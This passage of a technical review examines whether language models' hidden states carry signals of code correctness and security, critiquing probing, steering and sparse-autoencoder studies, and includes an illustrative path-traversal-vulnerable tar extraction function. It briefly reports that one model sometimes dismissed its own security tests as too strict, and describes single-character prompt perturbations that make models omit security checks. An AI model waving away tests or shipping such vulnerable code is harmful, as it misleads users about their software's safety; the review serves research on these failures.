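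A direction could still reflect surface features of the mutants, so Ribeiro and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite each mutant without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables. A rewrite can accidentally fix the bug or add a new one, so they reran the tests and kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant. That left 9,585 rewrites for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval.

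They fitted directions on these pairs and tested them in two ways: on held-out pairs of the same kind and on the usual four-way test with real failed attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent for mean-difference directions, averaged over models, prompts and hidden states:

| Fitting pairs | BigCodeBench four-way | HumanEval four-way | Held-out mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test benchmark's own | 56.7 | 52.8 | – |
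| MBPP+ | 35.2 | 44.4 | – |
| Synthetic | 21.5 | 42.6 | – |
| BigCodeBench mutants | 19.6 | 29.8 | 83.3 |
| HumanEval mutants | 22.2 | 47.6 | 71.6 |

The direction from BigCodeBench mutants scores 83% on the held-out test of distinguishing working programs from their mutants. The test seems to pair each reference solution with a single mutant, so guessing would score about 50%. Under the earlier normal-distribution assumption, 83% on pairs would correspond to about 66% in a four-way test. But when the same direction is used to pick BigCodeBench's reference solution out from among three real failed attempts, it scores 19.6%.

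Part of the loss comes from choosing the wrong layer. The layer that best separates mutants differs from the one that best ranks real attempts. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's validation tasks raises the score to 32.9%. Even with the layer that does best on the test set, the direction reaches only 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for directions from the benchmark's own pairs.

On HumanEval, directions from mutants score only 5 points lower than those from real failed attempts. Adding the rewrites to the fitting pairs changes the scores very little on either benchmark (to 19.0% on BigCodeBench and 48.5% on HumanEval). Using the principal component also makes very little difference, as does using every available mutant instead of one per task.

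### Incidental differences in the original pairs

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that isolating the fault doesn't help, but on BigCodeBench the comparison may be biased against the mutant pairs. The benchmark's own pairs contain the same authorship cue as the four-way test, while mutant pairs lack it because both programs come from the reference solution. If much of the original direction's 56.7% accuracy came from the authorship cue, accuracy should drop without it, even if the new direction measures correctness just as well.

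The other fitting sources show the same pattern. Fitting on MBPP+ pairs, which contain the authorship cue, gives 35.2% on BigCodeBench, while fitting on synthetic pairs, which lack it, gives 21.5%. The gap is wider for mean-difference directions that use the last token and the concept prompt throughout, which score 41% to 52% with MBPP+ pairs and 14% to 33% with synthetic ones. MBPP+ also has human-designed tasks and mistakes from stronger models, so authorship isn't the only possible explanation for the gap.

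Incidental differences seem to matter less on HumanEval. The four-way test has the same authorship cue there, but removing the cue from the fitting pairs lowers the score by only 5 points.

The rewrites show that a direction derived from mutants doesn't depend much on variable names and similar features, but they don't test what the direction derived from the original pairs depends on.

A more direct check would be to train a classifier on only the text of the programs used to fit the direction, and see how well it transfers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) does this for the directions that Marks and Tegmark found for true and false statements. A classifier that sees only short sequences of words is close to chance on most of the datasets, and the published directions transfer much better. In one exception, a direction fitted on statements that one number is larger than another classified only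 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in Llama-2-13B, and 55% in the 70-billion-parameter version. In the smaller model, the direction seems to have tracked which number was larger rather than whether the statement was true. Ribeiro and colleagues have no such text-only baseline for code.

### Artificial bugs and real ones

Mutants may also be a poor substitute for the mistakes that models make, and Ribeiro and colleagues favour a version of this explanation. A mutant is a correct solution with a bug added, whereas a model's failed attempt is a separate program that may use a different algorithm or misread the task. The rewrites don't remove this difference, since each one starts from a mutant.

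Some evidence from hardware design suggests that the two kinds of bug differ. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) asked twelve language models to review code that describes circuits, with real model-written bugs and artificial mutants in the same designs. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 mutants. One suggested reason is that a mutation changes a single visible token, while a model's bug is part of code that the model generated to look right. The results support this explanation only indirectly, because they are written verdicts on a different kind of code and both miss rates are low.

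The difference could also explain a score below 25%, which a direction with no information wouldn't normally get. A mutation can make a program look odd as well as wrong, so a direction fitted on mutants may partly measure how natural the code looks to the model. On BigCodeBench, the reference solution tends to have the lowest token likelihood of the four programs, so a score that favours natural-looking code would rank it last.

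The individual models' results on HumanEval mutants fit this idea. They are 60.7% for Qwen and 52.5% for OpenCoder, the two models for which token likelihood also did best in the 2025 test, and 39.3% for Mistral and 37.8% for Code Llama, for which likelihood did worse. Four models are too few to settle this, but it would be easy to check whether the direction still works among programs of similar likelihood.

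The HumanEval results also show that artificial bugs can be useful. The failed attempts on HumanEval came from much weaker models than those on BigCodeBench, and weaker models may make more of the small mistakes that mutation imitates.

To avoid this problem with mutation, Klassert starts with a program that a model got wrong and asks another model to repair it with as few changes as possible, keeping the first repair that passes the tests. In a trial, this worked for 80% of 1,000 failing LiveCodeBench programs. Klassert uses the repairs to label faulty lines, but each failing program and its repair would also make a good pair for finding a correctness direction, because the bug is one that a model actually made and little else differs between the two versions. The programs that can't be repaired this way probably have the deepest mistakes, and the pairs would leave them out.

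### One direction or several

The remaining explanation is that the model represents correctness differently for different kinds of task. Miglani and colleagues point out that incorrect programs all get the same label, even though one may need a new boundary condition, another may lack an update and a third may need a different algorithm. A hidden state that reflects one of these faults may not reflect the others.

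Research on truthfulness gives some support to the idea that the direction differs from one dataset to another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained linear probes on several question-answering datasets and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most pairs had a similarity below 0.5, and only probes with similar directions worked on each other's data. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUC of 0.18 to 0.47 on a second dataset, HaluEval. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.08.

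A common direction may exist even when probes transfer poorly, because training on a single dataset doesn't favor a direction that works everywhere over one that works only on that dataset. When *The Confidence Manifold* trained probes on three datasets together, transfer to datasets left out of training improved by 23 to 42 points for the three models it gives figures for. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), some Llama-3.3-70B probes trained on one domain failed badly on others, but a probe trained on all the domains did well on every one. This shows that the domains share a direction, but not that it would work on a new domain.

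Probing at the wrong layer can also make a shared direction look absent. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but from layers 4 to 10 they classified nearly all negated statements the wrong way round. They handled both kinds of statement only in the middle layers. The BigCodeBench mutants may present a similar problem, since choosing a better layer recovered 13 points.

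Larger models might have a more unified representation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth direction for affirmative statements agreed more closely with the general one in more capable models. All four models in the robustness study have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Ribeiro and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger ones.

Campos and colleagues tested transfer on two newer and larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, using each model's own programs, which removes the authorship cue. For Qwen3-Coder, a principal-component direction from LiveCodeBench had an AUC of 0.58 on BigCodeBench, almost matching the 0.59 for a direction from BigCodeBench itself. The BigCodeBench direction had an AUC of 0.73 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.84 for the LiveCodeBench direction. The pattern was similar for gpt-oss. Klassert also found above-chance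 transfer between these benchmarks for four models, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.84, but he used nonlinear probes, which don't have to rely on a single direction.

All of these AUCs pool programs from different tasks, and much of what transfers seems to be task difficulty. When Campos and colleagues trained and tested a probe on Qwen3-Coder's programs in the same language, it had an AUC of 0.891 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and 0.895 at the last token of the code. Probing after the code was written therefore raised the pooled score by only 0.004.

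A small signal about the program itself remains when a probe is tested on programming languages it wasn't trained on. The probe at Qwen3-Coder's last code token had a within-task AUC of 0.62 on its training language and 0.63 on the others. For gpt-oss, the AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.62. The training and test problems didn't overlap, but they came from the same programming contests.

These results don't rule out a general correctness direction. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted each direction on a single source, which the work on truthfulness suggests is a poor way to find a general one. A better test would be to fit one direction on programs that a single model wrote for several benchmarks, then use it to rank the same model's attempts at tasks from a benchmark not used for fitting.

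## Whether the model uses the information a probe finds

A direction could rank every program correctly even if the model doesn't use it when writing code. Researchers fit the direction using test results that the model never receives. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that later layers may never use the property that a probe detects. Ribeiro and colleagues judge their directions only by accuracy, so their results can't show whether the model uses them.

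Information is decodable if a probe can read it from the hidden states, and the model uses it if changing it changes what the model does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives examples of each without the other in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors for the parts of the image that show the objects, but swapping those vectors for others did not change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer, even though a probe recovered little about the count.

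The hidden state at the last token of a finished program can't have influenced the code, because the model had already written it. That state could still influence a later judgment of the code, but this is a separate question from whether it helps the model write.

### Steering, ablation and their controls

To test for use, researchers change the hidden states while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state h:

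h′ = h + αu,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1 and α is the strength. A negative α subtracts the direction. Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·u)u.

For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the projection h·u is 2. Steering with α = 1 gives (2.6, 1.8), with projection 3, and ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), with projection 0. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes an ablation experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who found a feature's direction with a linear probe, removed it, and measured how much the model's performance changed.

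Both interventions disturb the model, and a disturbance in any direction may make its code worse. Experimenters usually control for this by repeating the experiment with random directions of the same length. This control is a bit weak, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector lies mostly along directions in which hidden states hardly vary, and later layers may barely respond to it. A stronger control would compute a direction from real hidden states with shuffled pass labels and scale it to the same length.

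An intervention can change a probe's score without changing the model's behaviour, so testing whether the model uses the information requires measuring both. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that changing some features changed a probe's output but not the model's behaviour, while changing others affected both.

### Adding and subtracting a correctness direction

The strongest claim that models use a correctness direction comes from *Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. It reports steering experiments on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using MBPP+. Adding the direction to the residual stream fixed some failing programs and raised pass@1 by up to 15.6% for the smaller model and 11.0% for the larger one. Subtracting it broke some working programs and lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% and 11.7%, respectively.

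The abstract doesn't specify whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. If a model solved half the tasks before steering, a 15.6% rise could take it to 57.8% or to 65.6%. These are also the largest changes in the paper, and they would be inflated if the layer and strength were chosen on the same tasks used to measure them.

The losses are weaker evidence than the gains, because a net gain is harder to get by accident. A program works only if all its parts fit together, so almost any large enough disturbance will break some programs, and the abstract doesn't mention a comparison with random directions.

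Miglani and colleagues steered the diffusion model DiffuCoder-7B towards the internal states of passing or failing programs, and compared this with steering in random directions. Pass@1 was 0.433 without steering and averaged 0.429 across ten random directions of the same length. Pushing the states towards those of failing programs lowered it to 0.298, a much larger drop than random directions caused. But pushing towards passing programs also lowered it, to 0.388. In a follow-up with 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering, 14 when pushed towards passing and 5 when pushed towards failing.

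So the damage can be specific to a direction, at least compared with random vectors. But it may not be specific to correctness, because later layers may respond strongly to any direction that comes from real hidden states. Miglani and colleagues used shuffled labels as a control for the probe, but not for the steering.

They also found some evidence that the model doesn't need the signal. When they added random noise to the hidden states, the probe's AUC fell while pass@1 stayed fairly stable over the range they tested. This isn't conclusive, since the model's later layers may be more robust to noise than a fixed probe is.

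Steering has worked better for code that describes circuits. In *CASS-RTL*, Akyash, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) steer attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. To choose the heads, they measure how much each head's attention pattern differs between a correct and an incorrect design. To remove sensitivity to style, they subtract how much the pattern differs between two correct designs written in different ways. At each step of generation, they move the chosen heads' outputs part of the way towards those heads' average outputs for correct designs.

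On VerilogEval, a benchmark of circuit-design tasks, this steering method raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt from 18.2% to 28.8% for Code Llama-7B and from 37.1% to 48.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. A more standard steering method reached 24.3% and 44.8%. Ablating the chosen heads also reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads.

These gains are large enough to matter in practice, but they don't show that the heads represent whether code is correct. The average correct design also has the right syntax and a typical layout, so steering towards it may just help a model that is weak at circuit code write more conventional circuit code. Consistent with this, a model already fine-tuned on such code gained slightly less. Its score with five attempts per task rose by 5 points, compared with 7 to 8 for the other two models. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*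 (2026), which focuses mainly on secure code, also reports that steering attention heads improved functional correctness.

### A small model with exact labels

Test suites give imperfect labels, and large models have too many layers and tokens to try steering at all of them. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, avoid both problems by training a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. The model has to combine six numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, it can reach 425 with 10 × 50 − 75. It writes out its search step by step and can go back when it reaches a dead end.

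Nwadike and colleagues label whether the target is still reachable after each step, which a program can compute exactly, and whether the final answer is correct. Linear probes predicted the correctness of the final answer better than chance early in the search, and their AUC reached about 0.94 by the end.

They then built steering directions from the probe's weights, from the mean difference, and by directly optimizing a vector to make correct final answers more likely. None of these directions consistently improved the model's reasoning. The result from the third method is the most informative, because that method doesn't depend on a probe having found the right vector. These results show that a strong, clean signal doesn't guarantee a useful steering direction, though a puzzle model this small may not behave like a large coding model.

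*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar failure on medical questions. Training a small neural network to shift the model's internal states worked slightly better than shifting them in a fixed direction. The network corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 2.8 points.

One explanation is that code labeled "incorrect" can have many different faults, and steering along a single direction can't fix them all. If so, steering would work best when all the failures have the same cause.

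### Features from sparse autoencoders

PtTrust ranks lines using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a hidden state by adding together directions called features. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing, which single entries of a hidden state rarely do.

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, used existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to look for features related to correctness on MBPP. They gave the model each task with its three test cases and had it write one program. For prediction, they picked the features whose average strength differed most reliably between tasks the model solved and tasks it failed. For steering, they picked features that were active much more often for one group than for the other.

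They report that the best feature for predicting incorrect code has an F1 of 0.821, while the best one for predicting correct code reaches only 0.504. They conclude that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code.

The base rate explains this without any asymmetry in the model. Only 29.9% of the programs pass, so flagging every program as incorrect would have a precision of about 0.70 and a recall of 1. The last column shows the F1 from giving the same answer for every program, calculated from the overall pass rate:

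| Feature predicts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect code | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 | 0.82 |
| Correct code | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 | 0.46 |

The supposedly reliable error detector flags about 98% of all programs and does no better than flagging all of them. The feature for correct code looks worse but beats its baseline. Both have an AUC of about 0.6, which suggests they are similarly weak signals. The result is similar in the instruction-tuned version of the model, where the pass rate is 38.4%. The error feature's F1 there is 0.772, and flagging every program would get 0.76.

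Tahimic and Cheng's descriptions of the two features also don't fit the point at which they read them. They describe one as detecting irregularities in code and the other as mistaking well-formatted code for correct code, but they read both at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any code.

### What steering with these features costs

Adding the "correct" feature during generation fixed 4.04% of the failing programs and broke 14.66% of the working ones. In one repair, the task was to count the characters in a string. The original program returned zero for every character, and the program generated with the feature added counted them correctly with a loop.

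The two rates can't be compared directly because more programs fail than pass. Out of 100 programs, about 30 pass and 70 fail. Steering fixes about 3 of the 70 and breaks about 4 of the 30, so the pass rate falls from 29.9% to about 28%. Tahimic and Cheng chose the steering strength that fixed the most programs, without counting the programs it broke.

They suggest steering only when the error feature predicts a failure. That would hardly help with this detector, because at the reported cut-off it also flags about 98% of the correct programs, so nearly all of them would still be steered.

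Their ablation had a more striking result, but it shows only that the model needs the "correct" direction to write code, which is a much weaker claim than needing it to write *correct* code. They changed the model's weights so that no layer could write the direction into the residual stream, and 83.6% of the working programs broke, compared with 19.0% when they removed a control feature unrelated to correctness. But the model without the "correct" direction tended to write comments or nothing at all.

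The controls also show that an irrelevant change to the model's internal states can fix or break a program. Removing a feature that was supposed to represent incorrect code fixed 2.2% of failing programs, while removing the unrelated control feature fixed 5.5%, more than the 4.04% fixed by steering with the "correct" feature. The interventions differ, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. Steering very strongly with the "incorrect" feature made the model write a long run of eights instead of a one-line formula for the volume of a sphere, but strong steering with the control feature also ruined the output.

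### Attribution graphs

In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to predict correctness from the computation that produces each line of code, instead of from a single hidden state. They represent this computation as an attribution graph. To build one, they replace part of each layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder and reproduces that part's output from a small number of features.

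The nodes of the graph are the active features, the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and "error" nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. The weight of an edge is how much one node contributes to another, with the attention patterns held fixed. If a feature has a strength of 2 and each unit of strength adds 0.3 to the input of a later feature, the edge between them has a weight of 0.6. He and colleagues then remove the nodes that have little influence on the output.

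They summarize each graph as a list of numbers for a classifier made of decision trees. Some of the numbers describe the nodes, such as how many features are active, how strong they are and which layers they come from. Others describe the graph's shape, including how densely connected it is, whether it splits into separate pieces, how much influence passes through a few central nodes, and how many steps separate an input token from an output. The classifier also gets the influence of the error nodes and the probability of the most likely next token.

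The programs come from Gemma-2-2B's instruction-tuned version, working on MBPP tasks in Python and translations of them into Java and C++. The baselines include token-probability scores and scores based on how the hidden state changes between layers. This table gives AUCs for detecting faulty lines:

| Language | CodeCircuit | Best baseline | CodeCircuit, trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
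| Python | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.57–0.59 |

The classifier beats the baselines by a wide margin within a language, but loses most of that lead when it has to transfer to another language. Correctness directions similarly often fail to transfer between benchmarks.

The labels may explain some of the lead. They come from GPT-4o rather than from tests, and it was told to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong. If the first violation in a ten-line program is on line 4, lines 4 to 10 are all labeled wrong, even if lines 5 to 10 are fine. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled wrong, and the classifier can probably infer a line's position because longer inputs have more tokens and so more active features.

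A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a third of ten-line programs are faulty, with the first fault equally likely to be on any line. About 18% of lines then count as wrong, as in the Python data, and using the line number alone as the score gives an AUC of 0.68. With the higher error rates in the Java and C++ data, the AUC would be 0.74 and 0.72, as good as or better than CodeCircuit's. Faults may not be spread so evenly in practice, but He and colleagues should have included line number as a baseline. They also don't compare the graphs with an ordinary probe on hidden states, so it's unclear whether building a graph for every line adds anything.

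He et al. give one worked example as evidence that the model uses these features. The model wrote a binary search that set `high = mid` where it needed `high = mid - 1`, which can make the loop run forever. They found a feature that seemed to drive the error and set it to zero, and the model then wrote the correct line. A general correctness direction can't easily provide such a specific repair. But they don't report how often this works, or how often suppressing some other feature would have fixed the same line.

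### Restoring types the model failed to predict

Predicting a variable's type is a narrower problem where steering works well. In Python and TypeScript, programmers can label a variable with its type, such as `str` for text. Lucchetti and Guha (2025), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, started with programs for which a model filled in a missing type correctly. They then edited each program without changing its behavior, for example by renaming variables or removing other type labels, until the model got the type wrong. In one program, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` changed the prediction from `dict` to `Repository`.

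They took the hidden states just before the missing type and subtracted the average for the edited programs from the average for the originals. They added this vector at five adjacent layers as the model processed new edited programs. They tested only programs that the model got wrong without steering, so the starting accuracy was zero. On TypeScript programs with all kinds of edits, steering restored the right type in 50% to 60% of cases, depending on the model. When the edits only renamed types, the figure was up to 80%.

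The controls are fairly good. Random vectors did much worse, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance would help by giving the model another chance to get lucky. Vectors from Python programs worked almost as well on TypeScript, and vice versa. Steering almost always helped more than putting two solved examples in the prompt. The results cover five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, each tested on sets of 100 programs.

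Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a general mechanism for predicting types, and that misleading names can keep it from activating. The steering vector might instead cancel out the effect of those names, but either way the model could give the right answer without any new information about the program. Steering was less effective when the model's wrong answer was valid but too vague, such as `any`. The test sets contain only failures, so they don't measure how many correct predictions the same vector would make wrong.

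This experiment has advantages over work on whole programs. The answer is a single type, the model is known to have solved the original version, and all the failures come from the same few kinds of edit. A model that fails a programming task may never have been able to solve it, in which case steering may have no right answer to restore.

### From writing code to judging it

Even reliable steering wouldn't show that the model uses a correctness signal when it evaluates code. Steering could improve programs by increasing the model's attention to useful parts of the prompt, without any part of the model evaluating the result. When Tahimic and Cheng added their "correct" feature, the share of attention on the test cases rose by 14.6 percentage points.

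To test whether the model uses the probe's direction when it judges code, researchers would need to keep the program fixed and change only the hidden states while the model reads it. If the model uses the direction, adding it should make the model more likely to call a faulty program correct, and subtracting it should make the model more likely to call a working program faulty. Ablating it should make the verdicts less accurate overall. The researchers would also need to ask both "is this code correct?" and "does this code have a bug?", because a direction that just makes "yes" more likely would raise the rate of "yes" for both questions.

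None of the studies here runs this test. Those that steer the model on code measure the programs or types it writes, not its verdicts. Ribeiro and Devanbu's four-way test compared a direction with the model's verdicts, but it didn't change the hidden states to see whether the verdicts would change.

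## Security flaws in code the model writes and code it reviews

A program can pass all its functional tests and still be dangerous to run. Suppose the task is to write a Python function that unpacks a tar archive into a given folder. Here are two versions, adapted from an example in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, by Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy:

```python
# Vulnerable
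def unpack(archive, folder):
    try:
        with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
            tar.extractall(folder)
        return True
    except Exception:
        return False

# Fixed
def unpack(archive, folder):
    root = os.path.abspath(folder)
    try:
        with tarfile.open(archive) as tar:
            for name in tar.getnames():
                target = os.path.abspath(os.path.join(folder, name))
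                if not target.startswith(root):
                    return False
            tar.extractall(folder)
        return True
    except Exception:
        return False
```

Both functions unpack an ordinary archive correctly. But a file in an archive can have a name like `../../etc/passwd`, where each `..` means "go up one folder". The first function writes such a file outside the destination folder, so an attacker can use it to overwrite files elsewhere on the machine, a weakness called path traversal. The second checks where each file would end up and rejects the archive if any would land outside the destination folder.

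Functional tests check that a program does what it should. A security flaw is usually something extra that the program allows, so a program can have one and still be labeled as passing. CWEval, the benchmark that Sternfeld and colleagues use, has a functional test and a separate security test for every task. DeepSeek-Coder-33B passed the functional test on 82.7% of the Python tasks but passed both tests on only 38.7%, so more than half of its working programs failed the security test. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the figures were 88% and 56%.

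Newer models have the same problem. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts reviewed 20 failed attempts by each of six models. Kimi-K3 tended to leave out any defence that wasn't explicit in the specification, and sometimes dismissed its own security tests as too strict. Claude Fable 5 often reproduced open-source code from memory, including the vulnerability.

### Where security labels come from

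Some labels come from security tests like CWEval's, which cover only the attacks their writers thought of. For example, the "fixed" function above compares paths as strings, so if the destination is `/tmp/out`, it lets through a file bound for `/tmp/out2` because both paths start with the same characters. CWEval counts the original function as secure even though it makes an equivalent comparison.

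Other labels come from static analysers such as CodeQL, which search code for patterns of known weaknesses without running it. Researchers also take labels from the history of real software, marking the version of a function just before a security fix as vulnerable and the version after it as secure. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) cites a study that found 20% to 71% of the labels in such datasets inaccurate. It cites another study that found many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, which can't be determined from the function alone.

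Even with good labels, security and correctness are easy to mix up, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* separates the two by having GPT-4.1 judge the code's correctness without counting security failures.

Researchers have looked for signs of security flaws in the hidden states of models writing code and of models reviewing finished functions by someone else. As with correctness, a signal in the reviewer's hidden states may not have been present in those of the model that wrote the code.

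### Predicting a flaw before the model writes the code

Sternfeld and colleagues made small changes to each CWEval prompt by replacing one or three characters in a token, or swapping the whole token for a similar one. They made 18 changes per token, six of each kind, so a 100-token prompt had about 1,800 variants. They tested Code Llama-70B, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and Qwen3-Coder-30B at a temperature of zero, so any change in the outcome should come from the prompt rather than random sampling.

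Changing a single character in the task description was sometimes enough to make the model leave out a security check. DeepSeek-Coder originally included the path check in the tar function, but left it out when the comma after "otherwise" was replaced with a "V".

Across tasks, the changes did more harm than good, and changes in the middle of the prompt did the most damage. In most positions, only a few of the 18 changes had any effect, so the exact change mattered as well as its location. Some changes helped. For example, in a task about building a web address, altering the words "user ID" led Qwen3-Coder to add a check on the ID it had previously omitted.

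They then trained two pre-generation probes for each model, language and task, one to predict whether the code would work and the other whether it would work and be secure. They used only cases where at least 10% of the changes altered the outcome. The average AUC was about 0.70 for each model, with no consistent difference between the two kinds of probe.

Every example for a given probe is a variant of the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't inflate the AUC. But because the data is split randomly into training and test sets, a probe can do well by learning to recognise damage to a particular word. If most changes to that word make the model drop a check, some of those changes will be in the training data and others in the test data. Sternfeld and colleagues don't mention keeping all changes to the same token in the same set. Each probe also needs over a thousand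 labelled programs for one task, so the method can't yet give warnings about new tasks.

It's also unclear how much of the signal is about security. The joint label is 0 whenever the program doesn't work, so a probe could predict it fairly well just by predicting whether the program works. To isolate security, the researchers could have kept only the working programs and tried to predict which were secure.

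The results vary by type of weakness. Sternfeld and colleagues sorted the weaknesses into two groups of nine. The average AUC was 0.753 for weaknesses where the program has to check or clean untrusted input, and 0.674 for those where it has to choose a safe setting, such as a long enough encryption key. The AUC was 0.83 for command injection, where an attacker's text ends up in a system command, and 0.58 for weak DSA keys.

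Their explanation is that adding a check changes the structure of the function, which the model may settle before it starts writing, whereas a key length is a single number that the model may not settle until it reaches that point in the code. The two main exceptions fit this explanation. The AES encryption task had an AUC of 0.761 despite being in the "settings" group, and its fix takes several statements. XPath injection, an attack on queries to XML data, scored only 0.640 despite being in the "input" group, and its fix is a small local edit.

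This is plausible but untested. They formed the groups by hand, apparently after seeing the scores, so the p-value of 0.009 for the difference is probably too low. As a direct test, they suggest probing the states during generation to see whether the weak signal for settings becomes stronger.

Some flaws depend on only a few tokens. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives the example of calling `gets` in C, which reads input of any length, instead of `fgets`, which has a limit. It measures how closely the hidden state at each token of a program aligns with a "code security" direction in Llama-3.1-8B. In its illustrated pair of Python functions, the tokens with the highest alignment are in the secure version, and the insecure version has tokens with strongly negative alignment. This is only one pair, but the method measures hidden states at the tokens of the code itself,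 which a probe on the prompt can't do.

### Steering a model while it writes

Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, use probes during generation to decide when to steer. They first train a probe for each of nine weaknesses on pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions from a dataset called SVEN. They also compute a correction vector Δⱼ for each weakness j. The simplest version of Δⱼ is the mean difference between secure and vulnerable functions. At each new token, the method works as follows:

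1. It runs all nine probes on the current hidden state h.
2. If the probe for weakness j flags the state, it changes the state to h + α(t)Δⱼ. If several probes flag it, it adds all their corrections.
3. The strength α(t) falls exponentially with the number of tokens t that the model has already written, so that corrections don't build up and ruin the text.

Yu and colleagues measured the probes' accuracy on finished functions, which is a reviewing task. On a balanced test set, the probes were right 69% of the time for the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, 79% for the 7B version and 82% for the 14B version. When they asked the models for a yes or no answer, with a description of the weakness and four examples, accuracy was 51%, 49% and 40%, respectively. The 14B model's score was low partly because it gave no usable answer 27% of the time. About 55% of its usable answers were right.

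Specifying which weakness to look for helps the probes, and so does including the same examples in the prompt. Without those examples, the 7B model's probe fell from 79% to 68%. This test also doesn't show that a probe trained on finished functions works on half-written ones, which is what the steering uses it for.

To measure the effect on writing, they ran CodeQL on programs the models wrote for a set of security-related prompts, and separately measured pass@1 on HumanEval. There are four ways of computing the correction vectors, and the table gives the range of results across them, in percent:

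| Model | Secure, no steering | Secure, with steering | HumanEval, no steering | HumanEval, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 83.8 | 83.3–85.0 | 70.2 | 70.8–74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 76.8 | 82.9–85.7 | 79.9 | 81.2–82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.8 | 87.5–88.5 | 78.9 | 78.3–82.0 |

Only the 7B model's code became much more secure. The paper's summary says that steering raised its security rate by 8.9 points and its HumanEval score by 2.1, but these figures come from different versions of the method. The version with the 8.9-point security gain improved HumanEval by 1.3 points. The versions with the 2.1-point HumanEval gain, which is about three problems, improved security by 6.1 and 7.5 points.

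Yu and colleagues also tried to make the code less secure by subtracting the corrections. For the 7B model, two of the four versions made it slightly *more* secure, at 78.9% and 80.4%. They suggest that the nine vectors partly cancelled out because they subtracted all nine at every token in this test. Disturbing the hidden states in any direction might also account for part of the improvement. Steering with random vectors would help to test this, but they don't report doing so.

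When and how strongly to steer seems to matter. Steering at every token, whether or not a probe flags it, lowered the 7B model's HumanEval score from 82.0% to 77.0%. Keeping the corrections at full strength throughout lowered it to 69.6%, while the security rate rose only from 84.3% to 85.8%. The security prompts had no functional tests, so it's unknown whether the programs that became secure still worked correctly.

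The corrections don't transfer well to related models. Yu and colleagues applied vectors from Qwen2.5-Coder to the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models of the same size. The security rate rose from 75.3% to 78.0% for the 3B model, hardly changed for the 7B model, and fell from 63.6% to 58.2% for the 14B model.

### Verdicts on a function and its fix

The simplest way to use a model as a reviewer is to ask it whether a function is vulnerable. But F1, a common score for this, can reward a model for flagging everything, as it did with Tahimic and Cheng's error feature. If half the functions in a test are vulnerable, flagging them all gives an F1 of 0.67. Cichoń and Dmitruk show how much this matters by giving 68 models the same 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The model judges the two versions separately. These are the results for four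 of the models, as a percentage of pairs:

| Model | Flags only the vulnerable version | Flags both | Flags neither | Flags only the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 |

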